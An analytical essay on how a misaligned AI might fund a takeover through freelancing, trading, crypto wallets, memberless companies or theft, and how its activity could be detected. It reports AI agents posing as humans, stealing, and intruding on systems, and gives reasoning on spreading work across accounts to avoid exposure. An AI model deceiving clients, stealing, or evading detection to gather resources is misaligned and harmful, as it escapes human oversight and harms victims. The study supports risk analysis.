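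In a world with few AIs, which Karnofsky considers in his cautious scenario, a lone AI would compete mainly with people. It could charge nearly as much as they do and keep most of the difference between a human wage and its computing costs. This makes the growth rates in the first half of the table much more plausible than they would be in a world where anyone can hire an AI for a few dollars.

A shortage of hardware could also keep up what copies can charge, because there wouldn't be enough of them to do all the work customers wanted. Much of the benefit would then go to the owners of the hardware, who could raise the rent. An AI that owned its machines would do well, but one that rented them might still make very little.

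An AI could also pretend to be human. IT Business Net's *The Future Of Work And The Laptop Lifestyle* (2026) reports a view that freelancers with "human-based skills" are in more demand than ever because their work stands out from AI-generated material. A client who wants a human writer may pay human rates to an AI using a false name. Competition therefore puts the most pressure on AIs that are honest about being AIs, and gives them a financial reason to lie. They would gain less by lying if human freelancers used AI to lower their own prices, and Huxiu reports that 76 percent of freelancers on Fiverr, another large freelance site, already use AI tools.

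### How much freelancing could bring in

Upwork handles about $3.7 billion of work a year at its third-quarter rate. Fiverr's 2.4 million active buyers spent an average of $373 each over a year, according to IT Business Net, or about $0.9 billion in total. Together, the two sites handle about $4.6 billion of work a year, or $12.5 million a day, which is roughly 60 times the estimate for Mechanical Turk.

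An AI that started with $18,000, the lower estimate of the Omegas' stake, and doubled its money every eight hours would reach this limit within three days, because it would be trying to sell more than both sites' entire daily volume.

One percent of the market would be about $46 million a year. At about $2 per hour for an H100 chip, the rental price implied by Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4, this would rent about 2,600 chips all year. That is plenty of starting capital for an AI that needs a few servers and some savings. But even all the money spent on both sites would rent only about 260,000 chips, roughly 15 percent of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, so freelancing couldn't pay for an AI population like Karnofsky's.

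The part of the market that suits AI may also be shrinking. IT Business Net reports that Upwork's chief executive told investors AI had reduced clients' activity on contracts of $500 or less. Most projects on the Remote Labor Index are that small, and half cost $200 or less. Meanwhile, Upwork contracts of $100,000 or more increased by 7 percent in the third quarter. Larger contracts would let an AI earn more from each client, but clients are likely to ask more questions before spending that much.

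An AI could sell things besides freelance work. The Omegas turned to films because crowdwork was too small. The wider economy has room for much more growth than freelance sites do, but selling there also requires marketing and customer relations, which current agents are bad at.

### How much trading could bring in

Financial markets are far larger, but each further trade on a good prediction earns less. When an AI buys shares because it expects them to rise, its own purchases push up the price of each additional share.

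A common rule of thumb puts this extra cost at about σ√(*Q*/*V*) per dollar traded. Here *Q* is the amount the AI buys, *V* is the total value of the shares traded that day, and σ is how much the price typically moves in a day. If the AI's prediction is worth *a* per dollar before this cost, its profit is

*Q*(*a* − σ√(*Q*/*V*)).

Profit is highest when *Q* = *V*(2*a*/3σ)². At that point, the AI's effect on the price has used up two thirds of its advantage.

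For example, suppose $1 billion of a company's shares trade each day, the price typically moves 2 percent a day, and the AI's prediction is worth 0.1 percent. The AI would make the most, about $370, by buying about $1.1 million of shares. If it bought $2.5 million, it would make nothing. Having a billion dollars wouldn't help, because the trade is only profitable at a small size.

If a better prediction were worth twice as much, the AI could trade four times as many shares and make eight times the profit, or about $3,000. It could also trade thousands of different stocks, though its own copies and other firms' AIs would compete for the same opportunities.

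The most successful trading fund suggests how fast money can compound. Gregory Zuckerman's book *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) reports that the Medallion fund, run by Renaissance Technologies, made an average of 66 percent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018. At that rate, $10,000 would become $1 billion in about 23 years. But Renaissance has kept the fund to around $10 billion and paid out profits instead of letting them accumulate, because its strategies wouldn't work as well with more money.

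An AI might trade much better than Renaissance, especially if it were the only one of its kind. Trading could suit an AI that wants to turn a few million dollars into a few hundred million. It is a less convincing way to turn a few thousand dollars into a fortune in weeks, because the AI would need both an extraordinary advantage and enough luck to survive its early losses.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on outgrowing the economy

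In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated a broader version of this question on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that one AI project could improve itself so quickly that it outpaced the rest of the world. Hanson expected many projects to advance together by trading with and learning from each other.

In the post *Fund UberTool?*, Hanson asked readers to imagine an investor considering a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that can be used to improve one another. The company plans to keep the improvements to itself, perhaps selling a few minor patents along the way, until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what evidence could persuade the investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

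He argued that groups of tools often improve each other, but that the resulting rapid progress usually runs out. By his count, no more than three such episodes in human history had substantially changed the world economy's growth rate. He also thought that a project that shared its improvements would normally beat one that worked alone, because others would share theirs in return.

Near the end of the debate, Hanson estimated that Yudkowsky's scenario required an AI to double its abilities about 60 times in roughly a week. The Omegas' money would double only 21 times in a week.

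Yudkowsky answered that ordinary companies are a poor guide, because they don't redesign the minds that do their research. An AI that made itself smarter would also get better at making itself smarter. He compared this process to the first nuclear reactor, where each neutron led to an average of about 1.0006 further neutrons and the activity doubled every two minutes. If the average had been just below 1, the reaction would have died out.

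He also pointed to human evolution. Changes to the brain let humans surpass chimpanzees, which got no share of the benefits through trade. Separate AI projects might likewise find it hard to use each other's improvements if their systems worked very differently.

Under the growth rule, if the AI in Yudkowsky's project started with a billionth of the world economy, it would have to double about 30 more times than the economy to catch up. This would take ten days if the AI doubled every eight hours, but more than 35 years if it grew 1.8-fold a year and the economy doubled every 20 years.

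If the AI grows by trading, it can't keep up the faster rate for long. As it gets bigger, it has to sell more to the same customers, who will pay less for each additional item. It also has to buy more from the same suppliers, who can't build new chip factories quickly. It could outbid other buyers for a while, but once it is buying most of the supply, it can add hardware only as fast as its suppliers can make it.

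Hanson's argument is therefore strongest against an AI that depends on its earnings. Yudkowsky's scenario avoids the problem because his AI grows mainly by improving its own software. He also discussed molecular manufacturing, a hypothetical technology that would let a group build nearly everything it needed, with little need to trade. In these cases, earned money could help an AI get started, but the growth that let it overtake the economy would come from better software or molecular manufacturing.

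Trade in AI since 2008 has looked more like Hanson's picture. Several companies sell their models openly, and Anthropic's rivals needed only a few months to beat Fable 5's score on the Remote Labor Index. This doesn't show what would happen if one company's AIs took over its research and began improving faster than rivals could copy them. But until an AI can make its own hardware or no longer needs more, a hardware seller can slow its growth by refusing to sell to it.

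## Who owns the money and what it can buy

An AI must gain control of its earnings before it can spend them on hardware. A human freelancer can save her wages and spend them as she likes, but when an AI does the same work, the client pays the operator and the AI has no claim to the money.

### Pay belongs to the operator

The law treats an AI system as property. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein point out that the company that owns an AI therefore makes essentially all the decisions about what happens to it.

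According to Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, an AI can't legally be its operator's agent, because only a person can be a principal or an agent. American law still enforces the deals that software makes. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no human knew about it. The contract binds the people or companies using the programs.

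Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* describes a small example. An AI called Tally has $100 and 60 days to earn $10,000 honestly, mainly by selling a $39 guide to running a business like its own. After two days, it had earned nothing. Tally chooses the products and prices, but a human owns the business and opened the accounts that an AI can't legally open. If Tally reaches its target, the $10,000 will belong to the owner.

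Tally can spend the $100 but does not own it. Its kill switch is a file named STOP, which by Tally's own account works only because Tally chooses to obey it. Its real limits are a prepaid card and narrow access to accounts.

Honest work by an AI makes its operator richer. That is enough for Karnofsky's main scenario, in which the operator spends the profits on more copies. An AI with plans of its own benefits only if the operator spends the money as the AI would like, gives it a budget, or fails to stop it from taking the money.

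### Holding money without owning it

An AI could have a person own things on its behalf, as Karnofsky's lone AI does with its human allies. This works only while the two agree, because the ally is the legal owner and an AI can't sue him if he keeps the money. It would have to keep him loyal by promising him more money later or by threatening him. Allies are therefore less dependable than the AI's own bank account would be, and the risk grows with the sum they hold.

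A cryptocurrency wallet doesn't require this kind of trust. Whoever has the secret key can spend the money, and Qu and colleagues note that nobody can disable a wallet at the network level. One of their examples is Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social-media account and a wallet. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. That was a gift, so it is better evidence that software can receive money than that it can earn it.

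Having the key to a crypto wallet doesn't make the AI the legal owner of the money in it. Many wallets hold stablecoins, which are tokens that a company promises to redeem for ordinary money, usually dollars. Issuers such as Circle and Tether can freeze the tokens in a particular wallet. No company can do this with bitcoin, but fewer sellers accept it.

Newer payment systems for AI agents differ in how far they establish who is responsible. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has allowed an agent to buy. The user can approve a particular basket of goods, or set conditions in advance and let the agent buy later. In a dispute, the mandate helps show whether the agent followed its instructions. Card rules and consumer law then determine who bears the loss.

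In x402, a system from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, a website answers an agent's request with a price, and the agent's wallet signs a payment. The seller needs to know that the payment is valid, but not who is behind it. This leaves responsibility to ordinary law. Qu and colleagues explain that the law usually holds an AI's developer, deployer or operator responsible, but this only helps if somebody can find them. AP2 is designed for purchases that a user has authorised, which would be a problem for an AI outside human control, while x402 requires only a funded wallet.

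### Companies with no human members

A company would solve more of the AI's problems because, as a legal person, it can own property, sign contracts, employ people and sue an ally who steals the money.

The law professor Shawn Bayern thinks American law already allows software to run a company with no human owner. In *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015), he accepts that software isn't a legal person, but argues that an agreement can direct what a company does and can defer to a program's output. If the human founder then leaves, the software has no rights of its own but controls a company that does. Bayern and several co-authors extended the idea to English, German and Swiss law, and a post on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2016) describes company law as possible "housing" for autonomous systems.

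Bayern's main critic is Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*. According to Bayern, Scherer argues that courts wouldn't let a limited liability company continue after its only member had left. On this argument, legislators never intended this, even if the wording of the law seems to allow it, and judges would stop it as they stop other abuses of technicalities.

In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) answers that single-owner companies also once looked like a loophole and are now accepted. He argues that courts would find it hard to treat companies without members differently, because companies that have members only on paper could give software the same freedom in practice. If one state accepted companies without members, others would probably recognise them, since the law of the state where a company is formed governs its internal affairs. Bayern adds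 that such a company would still have to obey regulations, and that the state could sue to dissolve it.

In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) questions part of Bayern's reading of the statutes but accepts that at least one version of the technique would work, and is much more worried about the result. An algorithm could trade through a company without revealing that it is an algorithm. The company's employees could open bank accounts, meet customers and appear in court. LoPucki expects such companies to do best in crime, because an algorithm can't be imprisoned or deterred by punishment. Governments would struggle to find them, since most American states didn't ask who owned the companies they registered.

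The disclosure rules have changed twice since then. A bill to make companies name the people who control them had been before Congress for nine years, and LoPucki thought it had little chance of passing. Congress passed such a law, the Corporate Transparency Act, in January 2021. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, the ones LoPucki was most concerned about.

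Some states have instead ruled out legal personality for AI, as Idaho did in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Utah's law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for an AI. It is doubtful whether this blocks Bayern's technique, in which the company is the legal person and the AI only makes its decisions. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 comes closer to blocking it, since it would also bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company officers. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might one day have "electronic personality", but by 2020 it had decided that AI systems didn't need it.

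An AI probably wouldn't need to win this legal argument, because a company with an inattentive human owner would give it nearly the same freedom and attract less attention. A company with no members would be safe only until somebody challenged it, which becomes more likely as the company grows.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel et al., 2026) proposes "A-corps", companies that humans would own and AIs would run. One problem it addresses is that an AI can exist as many copies, so it is unclear whom a court should hold responsible. An A-corp would own the computing power and other resources its AIs need, and a court could fine it. The AIs in charge would have a strong incentive to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, so each company would come to behave like a single agent.

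A-corps might make AIs easier to govern, but would also put computing power under the control of groups of AIs that agree with each other. Karnofsky has to assume that such groups exist, whereas A-corps would give AIs a financial reason to form them.

### Letting AIs own property

Some people think it would be safer to let AIs keep what they earn. Hanson argued in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that people worry too much about whether future robots will share their values. He wrote that someone choosing a country to move to would care less about the inhabitants' opinions than about whether she could prosper there without being robbed. On this view, what robots want doesn't matter much if they get it mainly through trade.

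Hanson thought this would still hold once robots far surpassed people. Humans would then resemble retired people living on their savings. If the same law protected human property and kept the peace among robots, the robots would have a reason not to break it. But many states have seized one group's property while protecting everyone else's, so a shared legal system doesn't guarantee that human property would be safe.

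Salib and Goldstein make a similar argument with game theory. Suppose an AI shares 40 percent of its owner's goals. The owner would rather have one that shared 80 percent, so the AI can expect to be replaced and has a reason to resist. Humans can foresee this, which gives them a reason to strike first. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked. Threatening the AI with punishment adds little, because it already expects to be shut down. A promise not to shut it down isn't credible, because humans could break it later.

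"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. No court could enforce a peace treaty between humans and AIs, because the victims of a breach might not survive to sue. But courts could enforce small bargains, such as trading computing power for a medical discovery, and thousands of these might be worth more to both sides than winning a war.

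In a simple version of their model, the two sides can trade for three rounds.

- If only one side attacks, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing.
- If both attack, each gets 2.
- Each round of honest trade gives both sides 4.

Three rounds of trade are worth 12, which is better than 10. However, a side that expects an attack should still attack, because 2 is better than 0. If an AI thinks humans are equally likely to trade or attack, trading is worth (12 + 0)/2 = 6 and attacking is worth (10 + 2)/2 = 6, so it has no reason to prefer peace. With a fourth round, trading would be worth 8. The longer the two sides expect to trade, the more strongly each can suspect an attack and still do better by trading. Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, before AIs are dangerous, to show that humans intend to trade.

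They wouldn't give AIs every human right. An AI would have no right to copy itself without oversight, because AIs could soon outnumber humans and coordinate against them. This would rule out the step in Karnofsky's argument where earnings buy more copies.

Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues separately that property and contract rights for AIs would lead to better economic outcomes as AI workers spread through the economy. Even if this is right, we still wouldn't know whether the AIs would stay peaceful once they were rich.

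### Whether wages could pay for a later takeover

An AI with property rights could trade peacefully for years, save its wages, and attack when it was strong enough to win. The three-round model leaves this possibility out because it fixes the total payoff from an attack at 10, whether the AI attacks at the start or after two rounds of trade. If the AI could keep the 8 it had earned from those two rounds and then win another 10, attacking in the last round would bring it 18, compared with 12 for trading to the end. Real trade has no fixed last round to wait for, but savings could still make an attack more likely to succeed.

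Salib and Goldstein take this objection seriously. They conclude that rights would increase the danger only from an AI that was already a threat, could use its earnings to become far more powerful, and ended up so powerful that it would lose almost nothing in a war and gain almost nothing from trade. They think few AIs would reach that point. Even an AI that was better than humans at everything could gain by leaving less valuable work to them and concentrating on what mattered most to it.

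They also argue that rights wouldn't make weak AIs dangerous. But they say an AI that needed only some extra resources to threaten humanity probably shouldn't count as weak, which makes the claim true almost by definition. The claim therefore offers little reassurance about the AIs in this debate, whose main obstacle to takeover may be a lack of money.

Their strongest reply is that an AI powerful enough to threaten humans would attack anyway if it had no rights, so rights can only delay or prevent a conflict. This holds only if conflict is otherwise almost certain. Amodei's doubts that training inevitably produces power-seeking AIs apply here too. If most AIs would have worked for their owners without rebelling, paying them creates a new risk.

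AIs' growing wealth could also change the terms of peace. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that destroys 20 percent of all resources, with each side equally likely to win the rest. Each side can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than that. If the AIs' savings raised their chance of winning to 90 percent, war would be worth 72 percent of all resources to them and 8 percent to humans. Peace would still be possible, but only if the AIs got at least 72 percent. They could gain control of most of the world's resources without fighting, and humans who saw this coming would have a reason to attack while the odds were still even.

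To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would combine rights with duties. The law could forbid AIs from buying weapons or political influence and from improving themselves without human oversight, and could require them to report how they used their computing power. Courts would base penalties on how much a violation helped an AI become ungovernable, even if it had not yet harmed anyone. An AI that owned property would have something to lose, so fines might deter it. But the courts would have to catch violations while they still had the power to collect the fines.

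Humans might also find it hard to take the rights back. Salib and Goldstein think people would agree to do so after a frightening attack. This is plausible, but if AIs accumulate wealth slowly and lawfully, there might never be such an attack.

### What money can't hold on to

An AI that gained control of a large sum, legally or not, could buy computing power. But Qu and colleagues point out that a self-funding agent still depends on whoever hosts it. The host can shut the agent down no matter how much money it has.

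It could also hire people, for example through RentAHuman, a website where AI agents pay humans to do physical tasks. Qu and colleagues worry that sites like this could let self-funding agents employ people on a large scale, including for crimes. Early evidence falls well short of that. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes how Reece Rogers, a WIRED reporter, offered his services for $5 an hour and heard from no one.

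Rogers then applied for jobs himself. He got no answer about one that paid $10 to listen to a podcast and post about it. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic for an AI start-up, and sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. Finally, he agreed to put up flyers for 50 cents each and took a taxi to collect them. His contact changed the meeting place during the ride, and the flyers weren't ready when he arrived. After two days he had earned nothing, and every task was advertising for AI start-ups.

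One reporter's experience can't show what a rich and competent AI could do. An AI that earned 1 percent of the money on the two big freelance sites could pay for more than 400,000 flower deliveries a year at Adi's price of $110. But hiring people for errands is very different from controlling them. A worker who will deliver flowers may refuse to do something illegal no matter how much the AI offers, or may take the money and call the police.

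Money can also buy some political influence. American companies can spend money on election campaigns, and people who profit from AI already do. Leading the Future, a political group backed by AI investors and executives, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. An AI that controlled a company could pay for similar campaigns, though the politicians it helped could still vote to shut it down.

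Wealth is also easy to lose when a government is determined to take it. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, even though Russia had nuclear weapons. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia when the authorities arrested him in 2003, and the state then broke up his oil company. An AI would be more exposed than Khodorkovsky if it had no legal claim to its property and depended on other people's machines.

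A government may hesitate to freeze a company's assets if doing so would hurt the government itself. Doing this to a company that runs vending machines would do the public very little harm. But if the same company's AI ran hospitals, banks and power stations, the government might not be able to do without it. Wealth is most likely to lead to control when it makes other people depend on its owner, which can happen without any hidden plan.

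### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over most of this work, people lose much of their bargaining power, even if they keep the right to vote.

Competition drives the process, so no AI has to escape, lie about its identity or want power for it to happen. A company that insists on human managers may lose to one that lets AI decide faster and more cheaply. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want. The companies can also spend their profits lobbying for rules that suit them, which makes the change harder to reverse.

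In this account, the AIs' operators pay for everything, so the AIs don't need starting capital. They also never have to own what they earn. Nearly all of the money could come from honest paid work and would legally belong to humans throughout.

Whether this is an AI takeover depends on who ends up in control. If a few owners of AI companies could govern without everyone else's consent, a small group would have used AI to gain control that the rest of humanity couldn't take back. If the owners only approved decisions they no longer understood, control would have passed to the AIs, even if the owners still held the shares. Both would be takeovers, although nobody planned them. But competition could also leave everyone, including the owners and their AIs, unable to change course. Humanity would then have lost control without anyone gaining it, which would be a disaster but not a takeover.

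One objection is that people who own AIs can tell them what to do. If the AIs obey, shareholders can change how a company spends its profits, and voters can tax those profits and share them out. Human ownership is a safeguard, but only while people can understand what the AIs are doing and overrule them without losing too much. Most people also own very few shares, so they would depend on governments that no longer needed their work or their taxes.

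Property rights for AIs would weaken this safeguard. Salib and Goldstein would let AIs keep their earnings to give them less reason to fight, but human owners could not redirect that money, and voters could reach it only through taxes. The rights may be worth granting if the main danger is violent conflict, but if it is a slow loss of human influence, they could speed up that loss.

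## Earning compared with stealing: choice and detection

An AI has no legal claim to what it earns, so an AI outside human control has one less reason than a person to prefer work to theft. The financial columnist Matt Levine (2025) jokingly argued for theft in *AI Can Steal Crypto Now*. He had written the day before that the business model of AI is to build a superintelligence, ask it how to make money, and do that. On reflection, he thought the best answer was to steal everyone's cryptocurrency.

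An AI able to defeat humanity could presumably also steal from people, so anyone who argues that it would begin by working needs to explain why it would not steal instead.

### Why an AI that could steal might work

North Korea's government raises money by both earning and stealing, so its income allows a rough comparison of the two. Its hackers steal cryptocurrency, and its computer specialists take remote jobs with foreign companies under false names. According to the US Justice Department, both help pay for its weapons.

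North Korea makes more from theft than from its remote IT workers. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* (2026) repeats a 2022 official estimate that the workers earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Sanctions monitors found that North Korea stole $1.2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024, according to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*. The US State Department puts the total for 2025 at more than $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

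Theft can also be much faster. In February 2025, North Korean hackers took $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. That is about 280 times the roughly $5 million that one group of North Korean workers and their American helpers made from jobs at more than 100 companies between about 2021 and October 2024.

But a thief's income is very uneven. The monitors counted at least $1.65 billion stolen in the first nine months of 2025, so the thefts other than Bybit came to about $250 million. That may be no more than the workers earned in the same months. An AI that needs money soon can't count on another theft as large as Bybit.

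In 2024, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, considered how AIs outside human control might multiply. Its researchers had expected a shortage of money to hold such AIs back, but they changed their minds, partly because of a type of scam in which a fraudster poses as a company's boss or supplier and asks for a payment by email. METR estimated that an AI with 5 percent of this market would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year, according to a partial copy of its post on Longterm Wiki. Renting 10,000 H100 chips costs about $175 million a year. METR's researchers disagreed about whether fairly weak AIs would ever get beyond that scale.

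Five percent of the spending on Upwork and Fiverr would be about $230 million, so the markets for freelancing and scams are of similar size. But a freelancer, unlike a scammer, has to deliver something for the money and compete on price with everyone else selling the same AI labour.

Current AI systems also seem better at breaking in than at avoiding detection. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents completing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress is easy to check. One of its examples is finding security holes, where an attempt either works or doesn't. The agents did much worse when they needed stealth, strategic judgement or the ability to predict an opponent's actions. A thief needs all of these once people start looking for the money. Current agents are also bad at winning customers, but an AI that fails to sell anything loses only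 time and computing costs.

Getting away with it matters most to an AI that has good prospects. Suppose an AI expects to gain *F* in the future if it doesn't steal. A theft would add *G*, but there is a probability *p* that somebody catches the AI and it loses everything. Stealing is then worth (1 − *p*)(*F* + *G*), which is better than *F* only if

*G* > *F* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

The theft has to be worth more than a quarter of everything the AI otherwise expects if *p* is 20 percent, and more than all of it if *p* is 50 percent.

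An AI that people trust with more and more work has a very large *F*, so hardly any theft would be worth the risk. Karnofsky's patient AI, which behaves well while it waits for its chance, is in this position. An AI that expects its developer to replace it next month has much less to lose. An AI that has just escaped with no money and no computer also has much less to lose, and it may not survive long enough for a customer to pay. This may be why Karnofsky's lone AI and Tegmark's escaped Prometheus both start on hacked machines and look for paid work afterwards.

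A copy that steals can also put other copies of the same model at risk. A developer that catches one copy stealing has reason to suspect all the others and can retrain or withdraw the whole model, whereas catching a human thief doesn't stop other people with the same skills from working. But Karnofsky, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, expects scattered incidents in which AIs try to steal or lie, and doesn't think the world would stop using AI because of them. If he is right, one detected theft might do little harm to the other copies.

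### How two recent scenarios raise the money

In *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, the forecaster Alvin Ånestrand (2025) imagines AIs copying themselves across the internet without human oversight. His story branches off from *AI 2027* in mid-2026, after a company openly releases a model that can do this. By November there are about 100,000 of these "rogue" AIs, of which 70 percent try to make money, 20 percent wage cyberwarfare, 7 percent have miscellaneous aims, and 3 percent try to cause destruction.

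Ånestrand gives two reasons why the money-makers are so common in this scenario. People who release an AI to make money often give it starting capital, such as cryptocurrency, and an AI that cares only about money can multiply more efficiently. Most of these AIs send some of their income to the people or companies that released them, and the rest earn money only to make more copies of themselves.

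We can't tell from the 70 percent figure how much of the income is honest. Ånestrand writes that the AIs make money by both legal and illegal means, and that many resort to illegal ones, but he doesn't estimate the shares. Some of the legal work might still be done under a false identity. The clearest exception is the Black Box, a dark web marketplace where customers knowingly hire rogue AIs, although the AIs still have no recognised right to their pay. Many countries in the story later make it a crime to pay a rogue AI, while a few welcome the extra labour.

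If 70,000 AIs each needed one H100 chip at about $2 an hour, renting the chips would cost about $1.2 billion a year. To cover that by freelancing, the AIs would have to earn roughly a quarter of everything clients spend on Upwork and Fiverr, while competing with each other and with ordinary AI services. At least some of them would have to find other markets, steal, or live on the money they were given.

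Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares tell a story in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) in which a company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable and rents it to other companies, where its copies secretly begin to work together. The copies steal the file containing Sable's weights. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Sable then gets 2,000 chips through some combination of cryptocurrency theft, bank fraud, blackmail and computing power diverted from existing server farms.

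At the H100 price, 2,000 chips would cost about $35 million a year. An AI could earn that by taking in less than 1 percent of the spending on the two freelance sites, but it would have to find customers first, and Sable wants its own computer immediately.

Sable starts working later, after Galvanic has released a smaller version to the public. Its copies then spend two months accumulating resources by swindling vulnerable people and by taking remote freelance jobs while posing as humans. SuperSummary's guide calls the freelance income legitimate, but the clients don't know an AI is doing the work. None of the income the guide describes would count as honest starting capital.

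Yudkowsky and Soares present these details as illustrations, and the only part of the story they predict is that humanity loses. They compare Sable to a chess program that will beat you even though you can't foresee its moves. In their view, it matters very little if one way of getting money wouldn't work, because a superintelligence would find another. Karnofsky's human-level AIs have fewer alternatives, so evidence about what they could earn or steal matters more.

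### What somebody could notice

An AI that earns money in secret has to keep people from noticing that its workers are AIs, that many of them are one system, or what the money is for.

A client may recognise that a freelancer is an AI from one odd conversation. But a client who hires only one freelancer will hardly ever discover that a thousand others are the same system, because that requires comparing their accounts. To find out what the money is for, an investigator has to trace it after the client pays or learn what the AI is planning.

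Thefts and break-ins are easier to notice than honest work because they have a victim, who usually finds out and has reason to complain. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, disclosed on July 16, 2026 an intrusion that took place on July 11–13, and OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible.

A customer satisfied with an AI's work has nothing to report, but the work still leaves many records. A freelance platform can compare activity across its accounts, and a payment firm can see where the wages go next. A cloud provider knows how much computing power each customer rents. If an AI runs on its developer's machines, the developer may have a record of everything it wrote.

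Tax records can also expose a false name. In one of the North Korean cases, employers reported most or all of a worker's pay to the American tax authorities under the name of a real man, Andrew M., whose identity the conspirators had stolen. Someone in his position might eventually ask why his tax records show income from a job he never held.

Each of these organisations sees only part of what is going on, and that part may look normal. Karnofsky points out that an AI renting servers to trade might look like a group of people doing the same thing. The organisations also profit from the business. A platform takes a share of the freelancer's earnings, and a cloud provider wants customers who rent a lot of computers.

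In Ånestrand's story, a cloud provider notices several accounts buying large amounts of computing with cryptocurrency and works out that a very capable AI may be behind them. If the provider told the authorities, they would probably confiscate the AI without compensation. Instead, the provider or one of its employees copies the model and sells access to it. The authorities also go after the most harmful AIs first, which gives those that only earn money more time.

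### A million jobs

Even very rare mistakes add up. Suppose an AI does a million jobs, and each job has a 1-in-100,000 chance of leading to a revealing report. The expected number of reports is

1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10.

If the jobs are independent, the chance that nobody reports anything is (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000,000 ≈ *e*^−10, or about 1 in 22,000.

Ten reports may not do the AI much harm, though. If it has spread the work over 10,000 accounts, the reports will expose at most ten of them, and the platform can close those ten without learning that they were connected.

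To find the whole network, someone has to look beyond a single account. If each report has a chance *c* of leading an investigator to all the accounts, the chance that at least one report does so is about 1 − *e*^(−10*c*).

| Chance that one report exposes the network | Chance that somebody discovers the network |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10% |
| 10% | 63% |
| 50% | 99% |

A platform therefore gains as much from becoming twice as good at connecting a report to the other accounts as it would from receiving twice as many reports.

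The risk of detection also grows with the number of jobs. At $200 a job, the median price on the Remote Labor Index, a million jobs would bring in $200 million. An AI that wanted only $42,000, the higher estimate of the Omega Team's stake, would need 210 jobs, and the chance of at least one revealing report would be about 0.2 percent. By these figures, an AI is very hard to catch while it is earning its starting capital and much easier to catch once it has grown. Tegmark's Omegas stop at about $1 million a day because they too worry that growing further would expose them.

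I chose 1 in 100,000 only to make the arithmetic easy. Nobody has measured the real odds, and they could be much worse for the AI.

Copies of one model also tend to write alike and make the same mistakes, so an investigator who recognises these habits in one account may quickly find the rest. An AI that annoys people will hear from them much sooner, as the agents that sent spam for Bottleneck Labs did within three days.

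### North Korea's remote workers

The closest human parallel to an AI working undercover is a North Korean who does real work remotely, usually in software, for an employer who thinks he lives in the United States. American helpers lend him an address and look after the laptop the employer sends.

Prosecutors have published figures for several of these schemes. The table draws on the April 2026 announcement, the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* (May 2026), and Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026). The figures in the last row are still allegations.

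| American helpers | Period | Firms affected | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kejia Wang, Zhenxing Wang and others | About 2021 to October 2024 | More than 100 | More than $5 million |
| Erick Prince and others | June 2020 to August 2024 | More than 64 | More than $943,000 |
| Matthew Knoot | July 2022 to August 2023 | At least 4 | More than $250,000 |
| Michael Bostelle, Juan Pena Carrillo and others | 2019 to about July 2025 | More than 70 | About $3 million |

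The schemes lasted between one and six years, although investigators may have known about them for part of that time. Individual workers can lose their jobs much sooner. The Hacker News' *OFAC Sanctions DPRK IT Worker Network Funding WMD Programs* (2026) describes a company that hired a worker on August 15, 2025 and dismissed him ten days later because he kept logging in from China. As in the example of the million jobs, catching one worker doesn't necessarily expose the organisation behind him.

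The authorities have mostly stopped the schemes by finding the helpers. Knoot's part ended when the FBI searched his home in August 2023. In the Wang case, agents searched eight locations in October 2024 and recovered more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices. In September 2026 they searched more than 40 suspected sites in Texas, and prosecutors have charged 14 people in the related Ohio case and other parts of the operation, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Makes Progress in Dismantling N. Korean IT Worker Fraud* (2026). The Justice Department didn't explain in its announcements of the sentences what first led investigators to the schemes.

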